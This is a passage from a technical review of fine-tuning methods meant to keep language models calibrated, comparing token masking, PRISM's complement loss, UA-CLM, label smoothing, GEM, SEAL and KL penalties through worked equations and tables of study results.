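STM removes every example where the answer is B, because B's perplexity of 3.3 is too high. The model then trains only on questions of this kind whose answer is A, so its confidence in A will keep rising towards 1. DFT also raises confidence in A, but less strongly. Training only on high-loss tokens makes the model underconfident in A, at least until A becomes improbable enough to be included in the loss.

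EAFT avoids this bias because its weight depends on entropy, which is the same whichever label appears. A and B therefore get the same weight, and the loss still has its minimum at 0.7, as long as training treats the weight as a constant. Training on such questions is slower, however.

Conflict masking doesn't affect the 70/30 case, where entropy is too high, but it does harm when a model is already overconfident. If a model gives "5" a probability of 0.97 in situations where "5" is correct only 80% of the time, the other 20% of labels would normally lower its confidence. Conflict masking removes those labels as damaging, so training no longer corrects the overconfidence. EAFT keeps them but gives them a weight of only 0.045.

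These calculations apply when a model cannot tell the A cases from the B cases. With many passes over a small dataset, it can memorise each answer, and ordinary SFT then produces overconfidence too. STM might do less harm than SFT here because it doesn't directly train the model to produce the masked answers. Researchers would need to compare both models' ECE on new questions to find out which effect is larger.

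### Choosing or rewriting whole examples

A developer can also apply these ideas to entire examples, by leaving out those the model finds unfamiliar or by rewriting their answers. Gekhman, Kaplan and their colleagues found that models lost accuracy on familiar facts as they learned unfamiliar ones, which is a reason to filter. But the model can't learn any unfamiliar facts if the filter removes them all. Liu and colleagues selected for high loss instead of familiarity, and found that choosing individual tokens worked better than choosing whole documents.

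Wu and colleagues tested two ways of rewriting answers. In Self-Output, the model generates 32 responses to each problem, and the developer keeps a correct one with low perplexity. In Rephrase, the model puts the original answer in its own words. Both make the training text less surprising to the model. For Llama 3 8B, the average perplexity of MBPP answers was 4.83 originally, 1.69 with Rephrase and 1.16 with Self-Output.

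Self-Output prevented most of the forgetting, with average changes on other tasks between −8.1% and +3.1% across two models and two training sets. It also improved performance on the trained task every time. Rephrase was less reliable and lowered performance on the trained task in three of the four cases. STM had much the same benefits as Self-Output but needed far less GPU time. Preparing the MBPP data for Llama took about 4.5 minutes with STM and 16.8 hours with Self-Output.

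Self-Output filters the training data as well as rewriting it, because it drops any problem on which all 32 attempts fail. Llama produced a usable answer for only 213 of the 374 Python problems. The other 43% were dropped, and these were presumably the problems the model had the most to learn from.

The choice of response can also make a model more confident. If a model trained on unselected samples drawn from its own probabilities, the average gradient would be zero. But Wu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens. A model that gives A a probability of 0.7 would choose it about 77% of the time at this temperature, and training on the samples would move its probability towards 0.77. Preferring low-perplexity responses would probably make the model more confident still. Xie and colleagues' results showed that self-generated answers can be compatible with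 good calibration, but their training also included judging whether an answer was right, which Self-Output does not.

Another experiment by Wu and colleagues shows why retained skills are weak evidence of preserved uncertainty. They trained Llama on sets of its own Python answers that were all correct, 75% correct or all wrong.

| Training answers | Python (trained task) | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K |
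|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no further training | 59.3% | 78.2% | 72.6% |
| Self-generated, all correct | 60.6% | 79.3% | 77.3% |
| Self-generated, 75% correct | 59.3% | 79.4% | 77.8% |
| Self-generated, all wrong | 56.1% | 80.2% | 77.0% |

The model kept its other skills even when every training answer was wrong. A developer who looked only at ARC-Challenge scores might have chosen the version trained entirely on errors. Scores on other tasks are therefore weak evidence of whether training has reinforced the model's mistakes.

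### A comparison on translation

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (September 2026), Scholz, Thulke and colleagues tested STM, conflict masking and EAFT on a very different task, translation. They trained two instruction-tuned Llama models on about a million sentence pairs. Their version of STM masks a fixed percentage of tokens, those with the highest perplexity under the original model, instead of all tokens above a fixed threshold.

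The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B after training on translation between Spanish and English. COMET is an automatic score for translation quality. The general score averages eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction following. The control score measures whether the model follows instructions about the translation itself, such as making it formal or shorter.

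| Training method | COMET | General score | Control score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 66.8 | 71.1 |
| Ordinary SFT | 87.0 | 55.8 | 32.3 |
| STM, 25% of tokens | 86.5 | 53.0 | 32.5 |
| Conflict masking, 25% cut-offs | 87.0 | 55.0 | 31.5 |
| EAFT | 87.0 | 57.8 | 31.9 |

EAFT kept two more points of general ability than SFT, while STM kept fewer. None of the three methods protected the model's ability to follow control instructions. For example, after training, a model asked for a formal Spanish translation might translate "with you" as the informal "contigo" instead of "con usted".

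STM had looked better on the smaller Llama 3.2 1B. Trained on Spanish or Arabic, that model kept 4.1 to 4.5 points more general ability with STM than with SFT, though its translations were worse. The loss in translation quality was greatest for Amharic, which the model could hardly translate at first. STM is a poor choice in such cases because it removes surprising targets, and most of what the model has to learn is surprising. COMET for Amharic rose from 45.6 to 71.5 with SFT but only to 65.9 with STM, while general ability was just half a point higher with STM.

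Dataset size may help explain why STM did so much better in Wu and colleagues' experiments. With a few hundred Python problems, masking kept the weights almost where they started. A million sentence pairs can move the weights a long way even with a quarter of the tokens masked. The studies also differ in learning rate, which weights were trained and how tokens were chosen, so the cause remains uncertain.

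Conflict masking failed because almost no tokens qualified for masking. Batches averaged 2,773 tokens with low entropy and 2,619 with low probability, but only 0.36 with both. When the model gave the correct translation a low probability, it was nearly always unsure rather than confidently wrong. The conflicts that Diao and colleagues found in mathematical solutions are therefore not common in all fine-tuning data, so a developer should count them before relying on this method.

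### Why a masked token can still lose its uncertainty

Scholz and colleagues point out that these methods apply only to the text in the training batches and don't constrain how the model responds to other prompts. The model's predictions for the masked tokens aren't constrained either, because training on the other tokens updates the same weights that produce those predictions.

Suppose a training set contains a thousand short biographies, and STM masks the birthplace in "She was born in Lyon" because the model gave it a probability of 0.1. Birthplaces in other biographies that the model already gave a high probability stay in the loss, and each one trains the model to raise the probability of its top prediction after "was born in". In Ren and Sutherland's formula, masking sets G, the direct gradient, to zero for "Lyon" but doesn't change K, the overlap between "Lyon" and similar tokens elsewhere.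 If K is large, the model's top prediction for this woman's birthplace will also become more probable, even if it is wrong.

The selection makes this worse. Among the birthplaces that remain, the model's top guess is right far more often than in the full set, because STM has removed the cases where the correct town was improbable. Training therefore nearly always rewards the model for naming a town confidently. Masking "Lyon" also doesn't replace it with "I don't know", so the model gets no example of a better response to an unfamiliar name. The unmasked words still teach it to write "She was born in", after which it has to name a place.

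The masked word can also affect training indirectly. If the biography continues "a city on the Rhône", "Lyon" is still in the context when the model is trained to predict "Rhône", and the resulting update can change how the model processes the earlier words.

A small total update limits all of these effects, and this may be STM's main protection on small datasets. A direct test would measure the model's entropy and accuracy on masked tokens before and after training, and compare the results with those from ordinary SFT. It should also include facts of the same kind that were never in the training set. If entropy fell on those facts but accuracy did not rise, the model would have become more confident about facts it does not know, even though the mask kept the unknown answers out of the loss.

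## What do extra loss terms on uncertain tokens achieve?

Masking uncertain tokens only keeps them from training the model to be more confident, while an auxiliary loss (a term added to the ordinary training loss) can train it to be less confident. Some auxiliary losses compare the model with its base version on text with altered names, and others reduce ECE after alignment. Several recent methods instead change the loss during SFT, by penalising confidence in doubtful targets, rewarding high entropy where the model is wrong, or stopping the probability of any target from reaching 1.

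Extra loss terms on uncertain tokens can preserve the base model's uncertainty or teach the model a new signal. If the base model gave a botanist's birthplace a probability of 0.40, a loss that preserves uncertainty would keep it near 0.40 unless the training data justified a change. A loss that teaches a new signal, such as an annotator's risk score, does so regardless of what the base model predicted. The new signal may be more useful than the base model's uncertainty, but its quality depends on its source.

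### PRISM: a penalty on doubtful facts

Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, published by researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent in April, penalise confidence only on words that state facts. They first break each training response into "atomic facts", the smallest claims it makes, and mark the words that express them. Each sentence gets a risk score from 0 to 1, which is higher when the sentence has less support. They also record which sentences rely on facts from earlier ones, and pass risk along these links:

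effective risk = the larger of the sentence's own risk and the highest risk among the sentences it relies on.

Suppose "She was born in Lyon" has a risk of 0.4. The next sentence, "She grew up in the old quarter of the city", has a risk of 0.1 but relies on the first, so its effective risk is 0.4. If a third sentence relies only on the second, it inherits the second's original risk of 0.1, not its effective risk of 0.4. The first sentence's risk is passed to the third only if the annotations link them directly.

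The penalty on a fact token is called the complement loss:

penalty = risk × −ln(1 − p),

where p is the probability the model gives to the token in the training example (the label). Without the risk factor, the penalty is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 3.0 at p = 0.95, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. The total loss is the ordinary SFT loss plus λ times the average penalty, where λ sets the strength. Lowering p releases probability to other tokens, and the tokens that the model already rates highly gain the most.

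The penalty applies only if the label is already the model's most likely token and would remain so after a hypothetical reallocation. The reallocation multiplies the label's probability by a support weight w = 1 − risk and distributes the lost probability among the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. The table shows this calculation for a label with a probability of 0.8 when the second most likely token has 0.15.

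| Support weight | Risk | Label afterwards | Strongest rival afterwards | Does the penalty apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.39 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.45 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | No |

Xu and colleagues added the second gate so that the penalty would not train the model towards a different answer from the one in the training data. But the gate can also leave the riskiest tokens uncorrected. In this example, the penalty disappears once the risk exceeds about 0.46, and it never applies to a token with a risk of 1. Ordinary SFT still applies to these tokens, so the model keeps growing more confident in them.

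### Where the two pushes balance

The SFT loss pushes the label's logit up by 1 − p, and the complement loss pushes it down by λ × risk × p. If both gates are open and the two losses are averaged over the same number of tokens, the pushes cancel when

1 − p = λ × risk × p, so p = 1 / (1 + λ × risk).

The pushes on all the other logits cancel at the same point. With λ = 0.1, the value used in the main experiments on the smallest model, a token with a risk of 0.4 settles at a probability of 0.96, and with λ = 1 it settles at 0.71.

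The base model's probability does not appear in this formula. With enough training, the model would become equally confident in a birthplace the base model knew well and one it was guessing, if both had the same risk score. PRISM therefore teaches a new confidence signal, which is calibrated only if the risk scores are accurate and the chosen strength, λ, converts them into the right probabilities. A risk score of 0.4 might suggest 60% confidence, but reaching 60% would require λ = 1.67.

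The gate also tests a much larger change than a mild penalty would cause. For a risk of 0.5, it tests the effect of halving the label's probability, although λ = 0.1 would lower it only to 0.95. The gate can therefore block corrections that would have left the label far more probable than any alternative.

The penalty is stronger in practice than it looks in the formula, because Xu and colleagues average it over only the fact tokens but average the SFT loss over all tokens. If one token in five states a fact, each penalty counts five times as much as it would if it were averaged over all tokens. With λ = 0.1, the token with a risk of 0.4 then settles at 0.83.

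### What PRISM improved

The experiments used three pretrained models, each fine-tuned for one pass over 265,568 chat responses written by DeepSeek-V3. The table compares PRISM with SFT, SEAL and NOVA. SEAL teaches the model to reject doubtful targets, and NOVA removes unfamiliar training examples. The factual score averages three tests, and the general score averages tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following.

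| Pretrained model | Factual: SFT | SEAL | NOVA | PRISM | General: SFT | SEAL | NOVA | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 74.0 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 75.4 | 76.1 | 74.1 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 73.0 | 75.0 | 74.9 | 75.7 | 73.9 | 77.2 | 77.8 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 71.4 | 67.2 | 72.9 | 47.3 | 47.0 | 49.1 | 48.0 |

PRISM had the highest factual score on all three models, but the gain over SFT on Qwen3 4B was only half a point. The three factual tests are also weak measures of what a model knows or how well it recognises its own ignorance. Two of them, PopQA and TriviaQA, supplied five retrieved passages with each question, and the third checked whether a response agreed with a reference text. A model could improve on all three by reading more carefully. The study reports no ECE or AUROC, so it does not show whether the penalty improved calibration.

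On Qwen3 8B, the general gain came entirely from instruction following, where SFT scored 45.7 and the other three methods scored about 61. Without that test, PRISM's average was slightly below SFT's.

The ablations on Qwen3 4B varied the strength of the penalty and removed parts of the method.

| Version | Factual average | General average | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (λ = 0) | 74.0 | 75.4 | 60.8 |
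| PRISM, λ = 0.01 | 73.7 | 74.2 | 53.4 |
| PRISM, λ = 0.1 | 74.5 | 77.1 | 63.4 |
| PRISM, λ = 0.5 | 73.8 | 73.3 | 51.8 |
| PRISM, λ = 1 | 74.1 | 73.9 | 54.5 |
| Masking without reallocation | 73.8 | 75.0 | 61.7 |
| Reallocation without masking | 74.3 | 73.0 | 52.3 |

Xu and colleagues interpret these figures as a trade-off in which a stronger penalty improves factual accuracy but harms other abilities. But the factual averages show no clear trend and all lie within one point of each other. Instruction following fell by seven points at λ = 0.01, where the penalty is almost negligible, then rose by ten points at λ = 0.1. Differences between training runs could explain these swings, and repeated runs would be needed to rule that out. λ = 0.1 also looks best on the same tests that the main comparison uses.

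The evidence that masking and reallocation must be used together has the same weakness. Masking alone did slightly worse than SFT on both averages. Reallocation alone kept most of the small factual gain but scored eleven points lower than the full method on instruction following.

The paper is also unclear about what "masking" means. In the equations, every token stays in the SFT loss, and the mask only determines where the penalty applies. But the paper also describes a "knowledge mask" that removes doubtful facts from the SFT loss. If the full method did that, nothing would raise the label's probability, and the penalty would lower it until a gate closed. The balance formula would not apply in that case.

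### Raising entropy where the model is wrong

PRISM relies on an annotator to say which facts are doubtful. Krishnan, Khanna and Tickoo (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models via Uncertainty-Calibrated Fine-Tuning*, use the model's own mistakes on the training data instead. Their uncertainty-aware causal language modelling loss (UA-CLM) checks whether the model's most likely token matches the one in the example. If P is the probability of the model's top token and H is the token entropy in natural-log units, the loss is

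for a wrong token: −P × ln(tanh H),

for a right token: −(1 − P) × ln(1 − tanh H).

The function tanh converts entropy to a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the model gives its top token a probability of 0.9 and one alternative 0.1, so the entropy H is 0.33. The loss is 1.04 if the top token is wrong but only 0.04 if it is right. If the top token instead has a probability of 0.4 and six others have 0.1 each, the loss is 0.02 if the top token is wrong and 1.70 if it is right. Training therefore spreads out the probabilities when the top token is wrong and concentrates them when it is right.

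This loss replaces the ordinary one. When the model's top token is wrong, the formula does not include the probability of the correct token, so training makes the model less sure without teaching it the right answer. That may be enough for a model that already knows most of the answers, but it is a poor way to teach new facts. The loss would also treat "basically" as a mistake if the example had "essentially", and raise entropy over a harmless choice of wording.

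The researchers trained LoRA adapters for three passes over a fifth of each dataset. In CoQA, the model answers questions about a supplied passage, while in TriviaQA it must recall the answer. The table gives the ECE and the AUROC of semantic entropy for Llama 2 models.

| Model and test | ECE: pretrained | SFT | UA-CLM | AUROC: pretrained | SFT | UA-CLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, CoQA | 0.056 | 0.034 | 0.009 | 0.747 | 0.689 | 0.774 |
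| 13B, CoQA | 0.056 | 0.032 | 0.008 | 0.711 | 0.691 | 0.769 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.230 | 0.241 | 0.209 | 0.832 | 0.837 | 0.842 |
| 13B, TriviaQA | 0.213 | 0.224 | 0.137 | 0.837 | 0.841 | 0.845 |

The CoQA results are the clearest evidence that changing the loss can improve both calibration and discrimination. SFT made semantic entropy worse at detecting errors, while UA-CLM made it better than it was before fine-tuning, so UA-CLM added information about the model's reliability rather than only preserving it. Accuracy was almost the same with both losses, about 93% for the 7B model, so higher accuracy can't explain UA-CLM's lower ECE.

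The evidence from TriviaQA is weaker. The 7B model's accuracy was 71% with UA-CLM and 65% with SFT, and that gain alone could explain the three-point fall in ECE. For the 13B model, accuracy rose by seven points and ECE fell by nine, so higher accuracy could also explain most of that improvement. The gains in AUROC were less than 0.01.

The signal transferred to some new tasks. After training on CoQA, the 7B model's token entropy detected wrong TriviaQA answers with an AUROC of 0.827, compared with 0.720 after SFT. For biographies, the figures were 0.614 and 0.565. The researchers judged the biographies against text from GPT-4, which may contain mistakes.

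A further test measured how well entropy distinguished biomedical questions from the CoQA questions that the model had trained on. The AUROC rose from 0.783 with SFT to 0.903 with UA-CLM. But only the CoQA prompts included a passage, so entropy may have differed because of the missing passage as well as the unfamiliar subject.

UA-CLM worked better alone than when added to the SFT loss. For the 7B model on CoQA, the AUROC of token entropy was 0.625 with SFT, 0.696 with UA-CLM and 0.610 with a weighted sum of the two losses. For a model that answers questions about images, the sum did better than UA-CLM alone on some measures. Krishnan and colleagues used the sum there so that the model could learn the task before the emphasis moved to uncertainty.

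### Label smoothing

Label smoothing is an older and simpler technique that requires no uncertainty detector. It replaces the one-hot label that SFT uses with a slightly flatter target:

target for the label = 1 − β + β/K,

target for every other token = β/K,

where K is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and β is the smoothing rate. With β = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 128,000, the label's target is 0.90 and every other token's is less than one in a million. The label's logit therefore has no reason to keep rising for ever.

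Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned three pretrained models on three instruction datasets, each without label smoothing (β = 0) and with it (β = 0.1). The table gives the ECE on MMLU.

| Model | Alpaca: no smoothing | Smoothing | Tulu 3: no smoothing | Smoothing | OpenHermes: no smoothing | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
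| Mistral 7B | 0.134 | 0.094 | 0.096 | 0.028 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.113 | 0.073 | 0.050 | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.016 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.343 | 0.125 | 0.341 | 0.020 | 0.353 | 0.016 |

Accuracy changed by about one percentage point at most. Smoothing also lowered the ECE on two other multiple-choice tests with every model and dataset. However, the HellaSwag figures for Mistral and Gemma trained on Alpaca are identical in every digit, which suggests a copying error. The improvements are large for a method that adds only one setting. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that instruction tuning worsened calibration in every language tested, and proposed smoothing as a remedy.

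The smoothed target alone does not explain the gain on lettered questions. If the answer to a question is A, a model that learned the target exactly would give B, C and D less than a millionth of the probability each, so A would still have almost all of the four letters' combined probability. Smoothing must therefore help by changing how the model generalises to new questions, perhaps because it keeps the gaps between logits smaller during training.

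Smoothing does not preserve the model's original uncertainty. If the training answer is "Lyon", the smoothed target gives "Marseille" no more probability than "xylophone". Smoothing also applies the same rate to facts the model has learned and facts it has not. The study reports calibration errors but not AUROC, so smoothing may have lowered confidence overall without making it better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

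Huang and colleagues found that smoothing helped Llama 3 models less as they got smaller, from 8 billion parameters to 3 billion and 1 billion. They suggest that small models with large vocabularies can't become very confident in the first place. A model computes its logits from a list of D internal numbers, and a shorter list limits how far one logit can rise above the rest. They prove a lower limit on entropy that, for large vocabularies, grows roughly as

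|V| × e^(−ρ√D),

where |V| is the vocabulary size and ρ depends on how large the model's final weights and activations can be. If a model can't become overconfident, smoothing has nothing to correct and may only make it less confident than it should be.

The limit is valid, but whether real models come near it depends on ρ, which training can change. Gemma 2 2B is a difficult case for the theory. It has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and a D of only 2,304, yet it was the most overconfident of the three models and benefited most from smoothing. Huang and colleagues attribute this to Gemma 2's cap on its logits, but that explanation is doubtful. A cap squeezes the logits into a smaller range, which by their own formula should raise the minimum entropy. The theory also fits poorly with Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' results, in which smaller models were worse calibrated.

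### A different smoothing rate for each example

*Uncertainty Aware Learning for Language Model Alignment* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduces uncertainty-aware learning (UAL), which varies the smoothing rate according to how uncertain each example is. GPT-4 rates the uncertainty of every training example, and a linear formula turns the rating into a smoothing rate. UAL keeps the average rate fixed, so it mainly moves smoothing from some examples to others.

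Their results suggest that this matters for task performance. They trained Llama 2 7B on LIMA, a set of about 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and averaged its accuracy on four general tests. SFT scored 64.9 and uniform smoothing 64.3. UAL scored 67.7 in the main results but 69.2 in the comparison with uniform smoothing, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The researchers also set the rate from the tuned model's own perplexity. With 6,000 training examples, this scored 66.5, compared with 65.9 for SFT and 69.5 with GPT-4's ratings. They conclude that a more capable model should supply the ratings, but GPT-4's ratings and the tuned model's perplexity measure different things. The researchers describe uncertain examples as open-ended ones, such as casual conversation, and certain examples as those with few correct answers, which is mostly a difference in aleatoric uncertainty.

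A question about an obscure botanist's birthplace has one correct answer, so it would probably get a low smoothing rate. UAL would then push the model close to full confidence in a fact it may not have learned, while leaving it more freedom in how to phrase a greeting. This could help a model keep varied wording, but it does little for epistemic uncertainty, because the rates are based on GPT-4's judgment of which tasks are open-ended and not on what the model had learned before tuning. The study measured accuracy and response quality, not calibration.

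### Stopping before full confidence

Game-theoretic Entropy Maximization (GEM), from *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to preserving the model's own alternatives. Li and colleagues object that ordinary SFT lowers the probability of every alternative, even a sensible one such as "tea" when the example says "I like coffee".

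The simplest version of GEM moves probability only from the model's top token to the label, and stops as soon as the label is on top. In the botanist example, where three towns have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, GEM makes no update if the label is the first town. If the label is the third town, small steps bring all three to about a third, with the label just ahead. The model would then answer with the labelled town but remain very unsure of it.

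The version for real training is less strict. It forms a sharpened copy q of the model's distribution,

q = softmax(ln p / β),

and uses q in place of p in the usual gradient. The push on the label's logit becomes 1 − q, and each other logit goes down by its own q. Setting β = 1 gives ordinary SFT, while β close to 0 gives the simple version. A β between 0 and 1 treats the model as surer than it is, so training eases off sooner, and it also takes less from unlikely tokens.

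The main experiments used β = 0.7, which is much closer to SFT than to the simple version. At this setting, three steps with the first town as the label raise its probability from 0.40 to 0.76, compared with 0.81 for SFT and 0.60 for EAFT. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes GEM's updates as "sparse", but every alternative still loses some probability. GEM also has no stopping rule at β = 0.7, so the model's confidence can still approach 1 if training repeats a single label often enough.

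Even so, GEM made a substantial difference over a full training run. After three passes over a set of chat responses, Llama 3.1 8B had an average entropy of 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with SFT. Single responses were about equally good, but when the model wrote 100 attempts at each programming problem, at least one was correct for 82.5% of problems with GEM and 75.5% with SFT. Average accuracy on six general tests fell by 0.3 points with GEM and 1.5 with SFT. GEM also changed the weights less.

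These results show that the extra variety included useful answers. The main comparisons cover diversity, task performance and forgetting, so they don't establish whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy. A model with higher entropy than the SFT model could still have higher or lower entropy than the base model. GEM never directly compares the fine-tuned model with the base model, and preserves alternatives only indirectly, by changing the model less than SFT does.

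### What the terms do to a calibrated model

The earlier example of answers A and B shows how these losses affect a model that is already calibrated and cannot tell the A cases from the B cases. The table gives the probability of A that the model would settle on under each loss. The first column is for a question that always has the same label, and the other two are for questions where A is right 70% or 90% of the time.

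| Loss | A is always the label | A is right 70% of the time | A is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| PRISM, λ = 0.1, risk 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Label smoothing, β = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| GEM, β = 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| UA-CLM | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The extra terms counter overconfidence in a model that memorises its training answers, as in the first column, but each would make the model underconfident in at least one of these cases. The right strength depends on how much the model memorises, and a developer would have to find it by measuring calibration on new questions.

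PRISM doesn't change the 70% case because B's probability is too high for the second gate to open. The gate that lets risky tokens escape therefore also preserves some of the uncertainty that the model already expresses. Label smoothing moves a tenth of the probability to the rest of the vocabulary but keeps A and B at a 70 to 30 ratio, so confidence computed over those two answers alone would remain calibrated.

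UA-CLM gives the same result in the last two columns because it averages its loss over wrong tokens and right tokens separately. In a batch of only such questions, with all the probability on A and B, those two averages do not depend on how many answers were wrong. In a mixed batch, questions with more errors than average have more influence on the average for wrong tokens, so the model learns to be less sure of them. It learns which answers are riskier than others, but its absolute confidence may still be wrong. UA-CLM's very low ECE on CoQA is therefore an experimental result that does not follow from the formula alone.

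### A separate token for rejection

Selective abstention learning (SEAL), a 2025 method described by Xu and colleagues, adds a special rejection token to the vocabulary. During training, the model can assign probability to this token when the target doesn't fit its learned knowledge, instead of learning to state the target confidently. Another part of the loss discourages the model from assigning probability to the rejection token when it could have predicted the target correctly. When the model generates a response, a high rejection probability counts against a candidate continuation.

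The base model has no rejection token, so SEAL teaches it a new signal of uncertainty. The model can learn this signal and still have distorted probabilities for the ordinary tokens. For example, it might give the rejection token a probability of 0.50, one town 0.48 and two other towns 0.01 each. The 0.50 reflects real doubt, but if a developer removed the rejection token and rescaled the other probabilities, the first town would get 0.96 and the model would be overconfident.

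When comparing SEAL with PRISM, Xu and colleagues kept SEAL's penalty during generation but left out beam search, a procedure that compares several partial responses, so that all methods would generate text in the same way. SEAL might do better with beam search, which it was designed to use. The factual averages also don't measure how well the rejection probability separates right answers from wrong ones. Measuring that would require an AUROC for the rejection probability on questions the model had not trained on.

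## Does keeping the tuned model close to the original preserve its uncertainty?

The loss terms in the last section limit how confident a model becomes, but their targets do not depend on the probabilities the model had before fine-tuning. Developers can try to preserve those probabilities more directly by restricting how much fine-tuning changes the model's outputs, internal activations or weights. They don't need to detect which individual tokens are uncertain, because the base model's distribution is already spread out where the model was unsure. How well this works depends heavily on which inputs they apply the restriction to.

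### How a KL penalty holds probabilities in place

Suppose a developer adds a KL penalty of strength λ to the SFT loss. If b is the base model's probability for a token and p is the tuned model's, the loss on a training token y is

−ln p_y + λ Σ b ln(b/p), summed over all possible next tokens.

The SFT term pushes the label's logit up by 1 − p, and the penalty pushes each logit by λ(b − p), back towards the base model. The pushes cancel when

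p = (1 + λb) / (1 + λ) for the label, and p = λb / (1 + λ) for every other token.

The table shows where the label's probability settles if training repeats the same example many times.

| Penalty strength λ | Base model gave the label 0.95 | Base model gave it 0.40 | Base model gave it 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary SFT) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.975 | 0.70 | 0.505 |
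| 10 | 0.955 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Unlike PRISM's penalty, this one keeps a familiar birthplace more probable than a guessed one. It also leaves a calibrated model's probabilities unchanged. If A is right 70% of the time and the base model gives it 0.70, the tuned model also gives it 0.70 for any λ, and the same holds at 90%. None of the extra loss terms in the last section both kept that ordering and preserved calibration. But the penalty also preserves miscalibration. If the base model gives "5" a probability of 0.97 where it is right 80% of the time, training with λ = 1 corrects only half the error.

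The last column shows that a penalty strong enough to preserve the model's original uncertainty also stops it from learning a fact to which it had assigned a low probability.

### Why the choice of inputs matters

This conflict arises because the label and the penalty act on the same token of the same example. If the penalty applies to different text, even a strong one doesn't directly stop the model from learning that one botanist was born in Lyon, and the model can still keep its old probabilities for another botanist. But the penalty preserves old probabilities only on questions that share enough of the network with the text it covers. A penalty on Python code would do little to preserve them on questions about botanists, however strong it was.

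He, Chen and Zhu (2023) provide early evidence in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*. They studied RoBERTa, a small model pretrained to fill in missing words, which was fairly well calibrated at that task even on unfamiliar kinds of text. They then fine-tuned it as a classifier to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. After three passes through the data, its average confidence was close to 100% on ordinary Wikipedia text, for which the new task makes no sense.

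They compared several ways of keeping the classifier close to the pretrained model. Pretrained weight decay penalises the distance between the new weights and the old ones. Mixout randomly resets weights to their old values during training. In the last two methods in the table, the model continues to fill in missing words while it learns to classify, and a KL term keeps its predictions for those words close to the original model's. One uses the classification task's text, and the other uses Wikipedia text like that used in pretraining. The table gives the ECE on data from the same source as the training set and on data from a new source.

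| Method | Inference: same source | New source | Paraphrase: same source | New source | Common sense: same source | New source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.022 | 0.041 | 0.024 | 0.101 | 0.014 | 0.088 |
| LoRA | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.086 | 0.051 | 0.044 |
| Pretrained weight decay | 0.017 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.080 | 0.013 | 0.082 |
| Mixout | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.058 | 0.008 | 0.075 |
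| KL on task text | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.061 | 0.006 | 0.101 |
| KL on Wikipedia text | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.052 |

On paraphrases from a new source, computing the KL term on Wikipedia text instead of task text cut the ECE from 0.061 to 0.013. The Wikipedia version also gave the term four times the weight, but that probably does not explain the difference, because He and colleagues searched the same range of weights for both versions. The choice of text made almost no difference on the inference task. On the common-sense task, Wikipedia text improved calibration on new sources but worsened it on the familiar source.

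The comparison gives the last two methods some advantage, because He and colleagues chose those methods' settings using validation data from both the familiar and new sources, but chose LoRA's learning rate by its accuracy on the familiar source. The results also concern a classifier with two to four possible labels, so they are only indirect evidence about models that write free text.

Rudner, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning with Uncertainty-Aware Priors Makes Vision and Language Foundation Models More Reliable*, also focus on inputs outside the training set. Their Bayesian method starts from a "prior", a statement of which weights are plausible before training. Their prior favours weights that make the model very uncertain on inputs meaningfully different from the training data, instead of making it match the original model there. They report significantly better calibration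 on image and text classification, and better detection of new kinds of input.

A prior that makes the model uncertain about everything unfamiliar suits a classifier, which has no basis for confidence about inputs unlike any it has trained on, but it suits a general language model less well. A model tuned on questions about contracts should still be sure who wrote Hamlet, even though that question is very different from its tuning data. The prior could remove that confidence, whereas a KL penalty on general questions would keep it.

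### SEAT: closeness on copies with different names

*SEAT* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) presents Sparse Entity-Aware Tuning, a two-part method that aims to teach an assistant new facts without losing its habit of admitting when it doesn't know something. The method applies a KL penalty to text that closely resembles the training data.

The first is sparse updating. Before training, the developer freezes a random 80% of the model's weights, so only the other 20% can change.

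The second is a KL penalty on altered copies of the training examples. For each example, the developer replaces the name of its subject with an invented one and leaves the rest as it was. If the training question asks where Marie Duval was born, the copy might ask where "Wnzatj Kbyymf" was born. The total loss is

ordinary loss on the real examples + γ × KL(base model ‖ tuned model) on the copies,

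with γ = 1 throughout. The base model would say that it has no information about the invented person, so the penalty trains the tuned model to keep saying so. This targets the spread from one botanist to another directly, and the developer needs no data beyond the training set.

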